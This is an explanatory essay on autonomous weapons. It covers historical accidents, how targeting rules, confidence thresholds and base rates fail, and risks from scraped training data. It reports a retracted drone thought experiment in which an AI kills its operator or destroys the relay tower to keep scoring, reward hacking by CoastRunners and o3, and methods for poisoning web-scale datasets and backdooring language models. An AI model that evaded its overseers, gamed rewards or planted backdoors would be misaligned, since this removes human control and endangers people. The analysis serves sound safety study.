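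Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, but the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives the same number in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shells a second from one barrel, which is hard to believe. A later account gives eight shells in two seconds.

Early reports suggested a computer fault, but Lekota said the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrel and clamps it in place. The computerised safety boundaries belonged to the electric mode. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) had relayed a story in which a "computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, had reported that the armed forces were looking into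 a possible software glitch.

The military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. But Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. Young's information suggested that no one had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning outside a set arc. A later defence minister confirmed that the board's report was complete but did not publish it, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, so the public could not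 easily judge who was right.

If the board was right, this accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because a broken part turned the barrel. The gun did not select anyone, and no targeting rule differed from what the operators wanted. The accident does show that a machine can kill nine people before anyone has time to react, even without a software failure or hostile intent.

### The Vincennes in 1988

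The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and display them to the crew. Unlike the Patriot computer, Aegis had correct data on the aircraft, and people made the worst mistakes.

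The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the events almost second by second. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, while the Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats. One operator's console briefly showed an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the console's search range by hand and may have left it on the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He reported a possible F-14, and much of the crew accepted this. The airliner didn't answer repeated radio warnings. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment.

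Shortly before the launch, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's own data recordings show that it climbed the whole time and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired the first missile. Several of the crew later remembered its altitude as 7,800 feet. Investigators who consulted Navy medical staff concluded that stress may have led the crew member to fit the data to what he already believed, a pattern the report calls "scenario fulfillment". On the Sides, a smaller American warship nearby, the captain noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat.

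Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive, and held Iran mainly responsible. The investigators did not have the flight recorder or other evidence that Iran could have supplied.

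According to the investigation, Aegis worked as designed, but the design did not help the crew much. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended changes to the displays. *Machine Failing* also cites the Vincennes to support its argument about acquisition and software. Still, the captain, rather than a targeting rule inside Aegis, decided to fire on the airliner after his crew gave him a false description of it.

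### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023 about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites (DroneXL, 2023). The operator sometimes told the drone not to attack a site it had found, so, in Hamilton's words, "It killed the operator." Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* quotes a later part of the story, in which the drone destroyed the communication tower through which the operator could stop it.

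The society's summary of the speech called this a "simulated test", according to Gizmodo Australia, and news outlets reported it. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the correction, in which he said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He still considered the outcome plausible.

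The story does illustrate how a badly specified objective could reward an attack on the operator. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites, earns 10 points for each one it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. It scores 70 if it obeys, but 100 if it kills the operator first and then destroys every site. The trainers might subtract 50 points for killing the operator, lowering that score to 50, but the drone could still score 100 by instead destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders.

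This arithmetic depends on how the trainers set up the simulation. The drone has to be able to attack the operator and the tower, and it has to try such attacks often enough for training to reinforce them. It must also be allowed to attack unless it is told not to. In the society's original summary, a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". If the drone needed a "go" before each attack, killing the operator would stop it from scoring again.

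Hamilton said that no one trained this drone, so there is no result to examine. His view that the outcome is plausible is one officer's opinion, and even a real simulation would mainly have shown what it rewarded. The Patriot accidents are better evidence of how weapons do unintended harm, and neither involved a machine that resisted its operators.

### Would more capable weapons make fewer mistakes?

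The best argument for more capable weapons comes from the Vincennes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. Aegis showed the right altitude throughout, but frightened crew members told him the wrong one. Better software might also have saved the Tornado, for example by comparing its flight path with those of the missiles Iraq had. Automation did help in that war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth.

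But a machine in the captain's place might also have shot down the airliner. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Engineers could have turned the captain's other reasons into a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that has left a military airfield, is heading for the ship and doesn't answer warnings. The airliner would have met those conditions even though it was climbing.

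Another reply is that armed forces allow a weapon to do more as it becomes more capable. Hawley's history of Patriot supports this. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they had too little time to manage each step themselves. Nothing went badly wrong, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army came home full of confidence and began to rely on automatic mode, despite his warnings in 1992, and the two shootdowns followed in 2003.

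Suppose a weapon makes a mistake in 1 per cent of situations and is used in 1,000 of them, so it makes ten mistakes. An improved version makes mistakes in only 0.2 per cent of situations, a fifth of the original rate. But commanders now trust it enough to use it in towns and at night, so it is used in 10,000 situations and makes twenty mistakes.

Greater capability does not always have this effect, since commanders can also restrict a weapon. After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot. Hawley's account also covers only one system in one army. Still, an error rate measured in tests is not enough to predict whether a better weapon will kill fewer people by mistake, because that also depends on how much more its users will let it do.

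## How is a targeting rule specified, and what does it leave out?

An officer might order a unit to "attack enemy armoured vehicles in this area until noon". A human crew would know without being told which army is the enemy, and that the old tank on a plinth in the village square is a war memorial. Before a weapon that selects its own targets can act on the order, someone has to turn each part of it into a measurement or limit that a computer can check, and some of the order's meaning is lost in the process.

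### From an order to a target profile

An artillery crew that shells a crossroads at 11.15 has chosen a place and a time, and must make sure the enemy is there. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, calls this applying force to a "where and when". An autonomous weapon instead applies force to a "what", because its commander describes a kind of object and sensor readings determine where and when the weapon attacks.

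The officer's order gives the target as "enemy armoured vehicles". The drone over the farmland treats anything its image program scores above 0.85 as an armoured vehicle, so the rule covers anything that looks enough like the photographs people labelled that way. A burnt-out tank may qualify because it still has its turret and tracks.

The drone's profile no longer specifies that the target must be an enemy. A camera can't tell enemy tanks from friendly ones if both armies drive the same model. Engineers could add a condition that the vehicle has not answered a friendly identification signal, but the British Tornado jet that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 had not answered one either. The commander would probably have to keep friendly vehicles out of the square. The profile would then depend on the assumption that any tank in the square is an enemy, which the drone never checks.

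A targeting rule turns an officer's order to attack "this area" "until noon" into a set of coordinates and a clock time. The officer may have meant one road where scouts saw a column, but the coordinates also cover two farms and a village. The officer may have chosen noon because friendly troops were due at half past twelve, but if they arrive at 11.50, the drone can still attack them. A soldier would understand that an order to attack has many unspoken exceptions, whereas the drone dives at whatever passes its checks.

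Article 36 describes two overlapping sets, the things people want the weapon to hit and the things that fit its target profile. Its simplest example is the landmine. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything heavier than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150 kilograms (both figures are indicative). The second profile is narrower, but a loaded farm cart still fits it. Article 36 also imagines a commander who wants to destroy enemy armour and launches a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. To judge the likely harm, the commander must realise that every civilian car with a warm engine also fits the profile.

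That is harder to realise when the profile is learned. Moyes (2019), who wrote Article 36's papers on the subject, worries that commanders may not know what actually triggers a profile built by machine learning. A commander can understand a rule like "hotter than 60 degrees" by reading it, but must rely on tests when the profile consists of several million weights, and those tests sometimes produce odd results. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a demonstration video in which software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

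Armed forces normally do much of the target selection before anyone launches a weapon. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO's planned operations narrow the candidates in stages. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets are eligible. Intelligence staff locate and describe candidates and check how reliable their sources are. A review then assesses whether each candidate is a lawful target, commanders rank those that remain, and the crew must positively identify the object before firing. The Harpy, by contrast, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile signals and attacks a match without human approval. In Sari's account, the match serves as both validation and approval. Whoever defines the target category must therefore account for any problem the earlier stages would have caught with an individual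 radar, such as a doubtful source, before knowing which radar the weapon will attack.

### The confidence threshold

The profile must also set how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose for now that the software could give the true probability p that an object is a lawful target. The weapon could still strike something protected, which *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists as a "protection failure", or spare a real target, so that the "military objective" is "not achieved". The paper doesn't weight these errors, but setting a threshold for p requires weights. Let F be the weight given to a wrong attack and M the weight given to a missed target.

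If the weapon attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore

p > F/(F + M)

If a wrong attack and a missed target are equally bad, the weapon should attack whenever the target is more likely than not to be lawful. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad, the probability threshold rises to 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99. The same calculation shows what ratio a given threshold implies. The imagined drone's threshold of 0.85 makes sense only if a wrong attack is about 5.7 times as bad as missing a tank.

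The derivation assigns a value of zero to correct decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a fuller version from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. This version assigns a value to each of four outcomes: hitting or missing a target, and hitting or sparing a bystander. The formula has the same form, but F becomes the difference in value between sparing a bystander and hitting one, and M becomes the difference in value between hitting a target and missing it.

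Using a single F is also a simplification. If an object is 91 per cent likely to be a tank, the drone makes the same decision whether the alternative is a wreck or a school bus, even though striking the bus would be far worse. M varies as well. It is small if another drone can come back in ten minutes, and large if the tank is about to open fire on a platoon.

It is often unclear who has set these values. An engineer may pick 0.85 because the drone found most of the tanks in trials at that setting. This fixes the ratio of F to M, perhaps without the engineer noticing, and the officer who launches the drone may never learn what the ratio is. Senior commanders and governments seem the obvious people to set the values, and there is some precedent for giving them a number to set. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models choose military targets, uses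 the "Non-combatant Casualty Value", a threshold for acceptable civilian harm taken from American practice.

A legal objection to the whole calculation comes from the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which argues that nobody can reduce the question of who is protected to a formula or a number. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, no tank is valuable enough to make attacking a civilian permissible, and a treaty that many states have joined requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. This is a good reason not to treat F/(F + M) as a test of whether an attack is lawful. But any threshold implies some ratio of F to M, whether or not anyone approves of the calculation, so it is better to work the ratio out. The law doesn't specify a threshold, though it is hard to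 see how 0.5 could be compatible with the presumption of civilian status.

### When few objects are targets

Even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones when lawful targets are rare. Suppose the square contains 1,000 objects, 10 of them lawful targets, and the classifier detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990 objects. On average it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct.

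The general formula is Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to systems that flag people as suspects. If π is the share of objects that are targets, s the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate, then

probability that a flagged object is a target = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Nothing about the classifier changes in the following table, only the mix of objects in front of it.

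| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should attack only when at least 90 per cent of its alarms are right. This classifier meets that standard only where at least about 16 per cent of the objects are lawful targets. If only 1 per cent are lawful targets, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent to meet it.

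In 2003, Patriot crews faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automating the defences would have made more sense under heavy missile attack.

The same arithmetic explains part of the difference between a score and a probability. Suppose engineers trained the drone on a collection in which half the pictures showed armoured vehicles, and found that among test pictures scoring 0.91, 91 in 100 did. The odds in the test collection were even to begin with, so a score of 0.91 raises them about tenfold, to 10 to 1. But in the square only 1 object in 100 is a target, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same tenfold increase brings them to about 1 to 10. The true probability is about 9 per cent, far below any threshold discussed here, although the screen shows 0.91. Engineers can correct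 for this if they know the share of targets in the area, but in a war they may have only a rough guess.

That calculation makes the classifier look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that targets and bystanders look the same in the field as they did in training. Confidence scores can be much further from actual accuracy. According to an official quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021), one experimental program was right 25 per cent of the time while its confidence was 90 per cent.

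### Legal tests and sensor readings

Under IHL, whether an object is a lawful target depends on the circumstances of each attack, although we have so far treated it as a property that an object either has or lacks. For each attack, attackers have to meet the tests of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The rule of distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives, but not on civilians, civilian objects or anyone hors de combat (out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender). The drone measures none of these categories directly. The ICRC points out that a soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same readings as one about to shoulder a weapon. A programmer could not list the signs of surrender either, because states have never agreed on them. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the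 United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk.

Wounds are no easier to detect, because injured soldiers behave in different ways. One may lie unconscious, another may wave his arms in pain, and a third may move towards the enemy's lines to find a doctor. On a thermal camera, the unconscious soldier can look like a sniper lying in wait. A person can become legally protected within seconds, but a drone that locks onto its target half a minute before impact may not check the target's status again.

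These cases mainly concern weapons aimed at people, but they can arise with the farmland drone too. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, the drone's score for "armoured vehicle" does not change. Human soldiers also misread such situations and sometimes ignore them, but they can hold fire for a reason that nobody listed in advance.

Proportionality applies even when the weapon has found a real tank. The attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The threshold formula doesn't account for this, since p can be 0.99 when the tank is beside a full clinic, and the camera can't see the people inside. The sensor data doesn't show the military advantage either, because that depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying a tank that guards a bridge may be worth a lot, but very little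 an hour later if the bridge has fallen by then.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, minimize civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The imagined drone breaks ties by attacking the nearer vehicle. Its designers could give it a better rule, but it would then need an estimate of how many civilians are near each vehicle.

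Lawyers disagree about when these checks have to happen. The ICRC holds that people must make every legal assessment. Since no one intervenes after activation, it says, the user has to be satisfied beforehand that any strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time before it shuts down, would be lawful. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack, so verification can't be finished until a person or machine has found that object. He argues that the weapon therefore necessarily does some of the verifying, and that the proportionality assessment can't be complete at launch either, because it presupposes a verified target.

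The two positions lead to much the same result for a Harpy above an enemy air-defence site, because almost anything it could find there is a lawful target, but they differ for the drone over the farmland. The ICRC's approach would require the officer to rule out unlawful strikes on everything that might drive through the square before noon, which the ICRC accepts is possible only under strict limits. Sari's reading is closer to what happens inside such a weapon, but the drone would then be carrying out part of a legal duty with a camera and a clock, which makes the missing measurements more serious.

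### Military by nature or by use

A city bus might pick up soldiers from a barracks at six in the morning, drive them to the front, and be back on its usual route by eight, carrying people to work. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a similar example to illustrate the distinction on which the organisation relies most.

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars contribute by nature. A hill can qualify by location, a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while troops are sleeping there. The bus was a military objective by use at six and a civilian object at eight. Its shape,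 engine and number plate stayed the same, so no profile based on those features could have detected the change in status.

A target profile might include the bus's earlier visit to the barracks, but the bus would then still match the profile after the soldiers had got off. An object's purpose is even harder to specify, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

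Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would remove many of the worst cases, because these objects are easier to recognise and less likely to change their status. The ICRC's position paper compares a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine with one that targets utility trucks soldiers have borrowed. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but the second could strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

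Even so, limiting a weapon to military equipment such as tanks leaves some problems unsolved. A tank displayed as a war memorial has all the visible features of a working tank but contributes nothing to the fighting. A tank whose crew are surrendering is still military equipment, but the people climbing out of it are protected. The restriction also covers only which object the weapon selects, so it doesn't protect patients in a clinic next to the target.

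### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning can add another fault, in which the weapon recognises everything correctly and still does the wrong thing. Developers choose a number to represent their purpose, and training tends to strengthen any behaviour that raises that number, even if the behaviour does not serve the purpose.

In a classic example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players, although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished.

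In a more recent example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's language model o3 had exploited the scoring on several programming tasks. In one, METR asked for a faster version of a piece of code, but o3 wrote code that looked up and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated. METR was testing o3, not training it, so the result can't show which reward, if any, produced the behaviour. The boat example shows the mechanism more clearly, though it comes from a game.

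The farmland drone earned 100 points for striking a target vehicle and lost 1 point for each second in the air. Suppose the simulator still counts a destroyed tank as a target vehicle. A wreck 20 seconds away is then worth 80 points, while a moving tank that takes 90 seconds to catch is worth 10. The drone would learn to strike wrecks, and its average score would be high, so the trainers would discover the problem only by watching some of the flights.

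The trainers could fix this flaw by giving no points for wrecks. The small penalty for time is harder to fix. If the drone circles for 30 seconds while a crew decides whether to surrender, it loses 30 points and gains nothing, because the reward has no term for surrender. The trainers could subtract 200 points for killing people who have surrendered, but the simulator would then have to depict every form of surrender and score each case correctly, and no programmer can list every form.

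### Narrower profiles, areas and times

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer much of this by pointing to weapons with tight limits. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians, or against military vehicles. Even critics tend to accept some autonomous weapons. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) reports that purely defensive systems aimed at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, are not regarded as problematic, because they react faster than people can and protect inhabited areas.

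The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the officer replaces the square with a single stretch of road and woodland that holds 60 objects, 8 of them lawful targets. The same classifier raises 7.6 correct alarms and about 1 false one, so 88 per cent of its alarms are right, up from 32 per cent. The smaller area leaves out two lawful targets but avoids nearly 19 false alarms. A shorter flight also helps, because fewer vehicles can drive in after the scouts have counted.

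A stricter profile can have a similar effect. In the model in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, false alarms fall very quickly as the system requires more matching features. If there are 20 features and an ordinary vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of matching each one, about 14 per cent of ordinary vehicles match at least four, 1.7 per cent match at least six and 0.1 per cent match at least eight. Real targets still pass until the system requires more features than they usually show, after which it misses more and more of them. The model assumes that accidental matches are unrelated, which is optimistic for a battlefield. A combine harvester is large, hot, slow and metallic all at once, so requiring more features would rule it out more slowly than these figures suggest.

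Article 36 notes, however, that a very narrow profile may fail to recognise a real target whose sensor data don't quite fit. A crew can make this more likely by hanging nets and logs on their tank. After a few such failures, the commander may well ask for a lower threshold or a broader profile, which would make possible again all the false alarms that the stricter settings had removed.

Limits on where and when a drone may attack depend on knowledge that can go out of date. The 60 objects on that stretch of road were counted at one moment, and a family with a tractor may come out of the wood a minute later. An officer can be fairly sure what will enter an area at sea or around a fenced air base, but not in a city, where even a smaller box on the map still contains flats and shops. Shrinking the box also doesn't help the drone detect things it can't measure, such as surrender. In an empty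 field with a single tank, the classifier may be right every time and the drone may still kill a crew who are trying to surrender.

Strict limits also remove some of the reason for using such a weapon. Article 36 lists among the weapon's advantages the ability to hit things whose exact location the commander doesn't know. An officer who knows an area well enough to be sure it contains only enemy tanks can often mark the tanks himself and leave only the steering to the drone. That doesn't apply to a ship's gun that must fire within seconds, or to a drone that loses its link before the operator has seen the target. But over the farmland, the officer is most tempted to let the drone search when he knows least about what else it might find.

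## What can go wrong when a weapon learns from scraped data?

The farmland drone's scores for "armoured vehicle" depend on pictures that people collected and labelled, perhaps years before the flight, so a fault in the collection can become a fault in the targeting rule. Engineers would have to look through the data to find such a fault at its source, and a collection scraped from the internet can hold billions of items.

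### From web pages to the drone

A small company that wanted to build the drone's image program cheaply would probably start from a general model that another organisation had trained on scraped pictures. One public collection, LAION-5B, lists the web addresses of five billion images, each with a caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues describe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how such collections grew from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions, too many to check by hand.

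Software filters the scraped data and may drop broken links, tiny images, pornography and captions that don't seem to match their pictures. Filters let a lot of unwanted material through, and critics found explicit and racist material in LAION-400M, a scraped collection of images and captions. Filters can also remove pictures useful for training a weapon, since a filter against gore would discard many photographs of wounded soldiers.

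The caption serves as the label. During pretraining, the program turns every picture and every caption into a list of numbers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until matching pairs have similar lists and mismatched pairs do not. Afterwards, the program can compare a new picture with the phrases "a tank" and "a tractor" and report which is closer. (A general language model learns from scraped text instead, by predicting the next word. It would be of little use for steering a drone, but it could draft a targeting report for an officer.)

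The company would then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more relevant collection, such as aerial footage in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it. Finally, it would compress the model to fit the drone's computer. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks a network with 100 million weights from 400 megabytes to 100. Engineers can also delete weights that are close to zero, or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. They would normally check that the average accuracy has barely fallen. But rare objects have little effect on the average, so the compressed model may have become much worse at recognising them.

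For weapons, the later steps of this route are better documented than the earlier ones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, arms companies can now use a platform called Avengers Labs to train models on labelled battlefield frames. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, which relays a New York Times report, says that a tested model goes onto the drone's onboard computer. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) report in *Mind the Gap* that commercial AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data. But the claim that a drone's image program was first trained on pictures from the web is an inference from civilian practice, where a pretrained model saves a great deal of time and money. The compression methods are also an inference, though some compression is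 likely on any small chip.

### Missing cases

Suppose 40 of the 200,000 photographs in the drone's training collection show combine harvesters. A program that classified them all as armoured vehicles would be wrong about 0.02 per cent of the collection. The harvesters contribute so little to the average loss that the program may never learn to tell them apart from armoured vehicles. A test on 10,000 photographs from the same source would include about two harvesters, so the mistake would barely affect the test score either.

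The gaps in a collection of images depend on why people took them. People who post photographs of tanks often take them at parades and museums, from the side and in good light, while a drone films a tank from above, when it may be muddy and under a net. Combat footage provides those missing views but has other gaps. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s exclusive war data trains AI* describes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, in which a soldier jumps or a driver swerves to avoid a drone. Because crews film what they are hunting, such an archive probably contains many soldiers running for cover but very few farmers walking home or soldiers whose surrender a crew accepted.

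Civilian objects may still appear in the background. If annotators leave a tractor unlabelled, the program learns to ignore it, which is useful. But it learns this only from tractors that were near a battle, and most of the farmers may have fled before the battle. The program will still score an object that was missing from its training data, and the score can be high, as it can in other unfamiliar conditions.

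### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than one might expect. Carlini and colleagues note that modern neural networks tolerate large amounts of them, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the true probability that an object with a certain appearance is an armoured vehicle, and suppose annotators pick the wrong one of two labels at random in a share e of cases. The share of such objects that end up with the label "armoured vehicle" is

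p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as e is below one half, a program that has learned these labels perfectly still gives higher scores to objects that are more likely to be armoured vehicles. If e is 0.1, its scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1. The drone's threshold of 0.85 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.94, so the drone becomes slightly more cautious. If e is 0.2, no object scores above 0.8, so the drone never attacks.

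Consistent labelling mistakes are far more dangerous than random ones. Suppose annotators see pickup trucks with men in the back and label nine out of ten as military, although half of them carry farm workers. The program learns to give these trucks a score of about 0.9 for being military, and a drone that hunts military vehicles attacks them. Another 100,000 pictures wouldn't help if the same people labelled them the same way. A test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the annotators would have labelled the test pictures too, so the program's mistakes would match theirs and count as correct.

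People are even harder to label. On a thermal camera, a man in a field may appear as a few dozen bright pixels, too few to show whether he is holding a rifle or a shovel. If the video ends with a drone hitting him, the annotator may well take the attack as evidence that he was a soldier. The label then records the drone crew's decision, and the program learns to repeat it whether or not it was right.

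### Features that accompany a class by accident

A program can also learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct, because training reinforces any difference in the footage that predicts the label. Developers on Avengers Labs can choose footage by category from a menu, such as tanks in winter or lorries at night, according to the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini. If a developer trained a program on only those two categories, it might label all of that footage correctly by telling snow from darkness. It would then classify a lorry on a snowy road as a tank.

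A competent developer would add pictures of tanks in summer and lorries by day, but subtler cases are harder to anticipate. If most close views of tanks come from the last seconds before impact, when the radio signal often fades, static in the picture may raise the score for "tank". The model can make similar mistakes about people. If soldiers in drone footage mostly walk in single file along a line of trees to stay hidden, the model may mistake a family fleeing a village in the same way for soldiers.

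Engineers can test for this by pasting the same vehicle onto different backgrounds and checking whether the score changes, but they will find only the features they thought to vary. They could also examine which parts of a picture affect the score most, but if the tank's tracks stand out, that doesn't show whether the program responds to the tracks or the mud on them.

### Data poisoning

Some false items get into scraped collections without any hostile plan. For example, someone posts a scene from a video game as news, or a photograph of a model kit with the caption "T-72 tank". In data poisoning, someone plants such items to change what a model learns.

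Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get false pictures into a web-scale collection. Since LAION-400M contains only addresses and captions, its users must download the pictures themselves, and a picture may have changed since the collectors recorded its caption. Some of the websites' domain names had lapsed and were for sale. The researchers calculated in 2023 that a buyer could have controlled about 40,000 of the pictures (0.01 per cent) for $60 a year. Across the ten collections they studied, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that such a buyer could have poisoned. They also found that an official snapshot of Wikipedia can preserve a false edit even if moderators reverse it minutes later.

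The researchers measured the effect by training an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had altered 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection. This let them make the model misclassify one particular image as an object of their choice in 60 per cent of attempts. They never altered a picture that anyone else would download. They also searched two collections for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none.

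The $60 figure is out of date. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as pictures that a website has resized. Three large collections released after the paper's first version had no such check.

Previous studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later tested this assumption on text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned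 documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The models were meant to write normally until they met a certain phrase, then produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

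Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000. In another test, they created a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Neither study shows a compromised weapon. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. Making a language model produce gibberish is also very different from making an image program mistake a bus for a tank. Carlini and colleagues did use an image model, but they changed its answer for only one fixed picture, and a drone's camera will hardly ever take exactly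 the same picture twice.

To affect the farmland drone, planted pictures would have to get past the filters and change the weights in a way that survived compression and fine-tuning on military footage. The attacker would also have to guess which collection the manufacturer would use. These are real obstacles, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they reduce the risk for a weapon. Ordinary acceptance tests could not rule out a backdoor in a particular drone, because a program with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one if the testers don't know the trigger.

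### Commercial models in targeting

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their systems separate from commercial foundation models, which are general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Engineers who work on military and safety-critical systems are supposed to document every component and how it was made, a requirement known as traceability. They can't do this for a commercial foundation model, because its developer has scraped much of the data from unknown sources and has paid people to label data and rate the model's answers. Any of these sources or workers could have introduced a weakness, on purpose or by accident, so an army that fine-tunes such a model can't guarantee that nobody has tampered with it.

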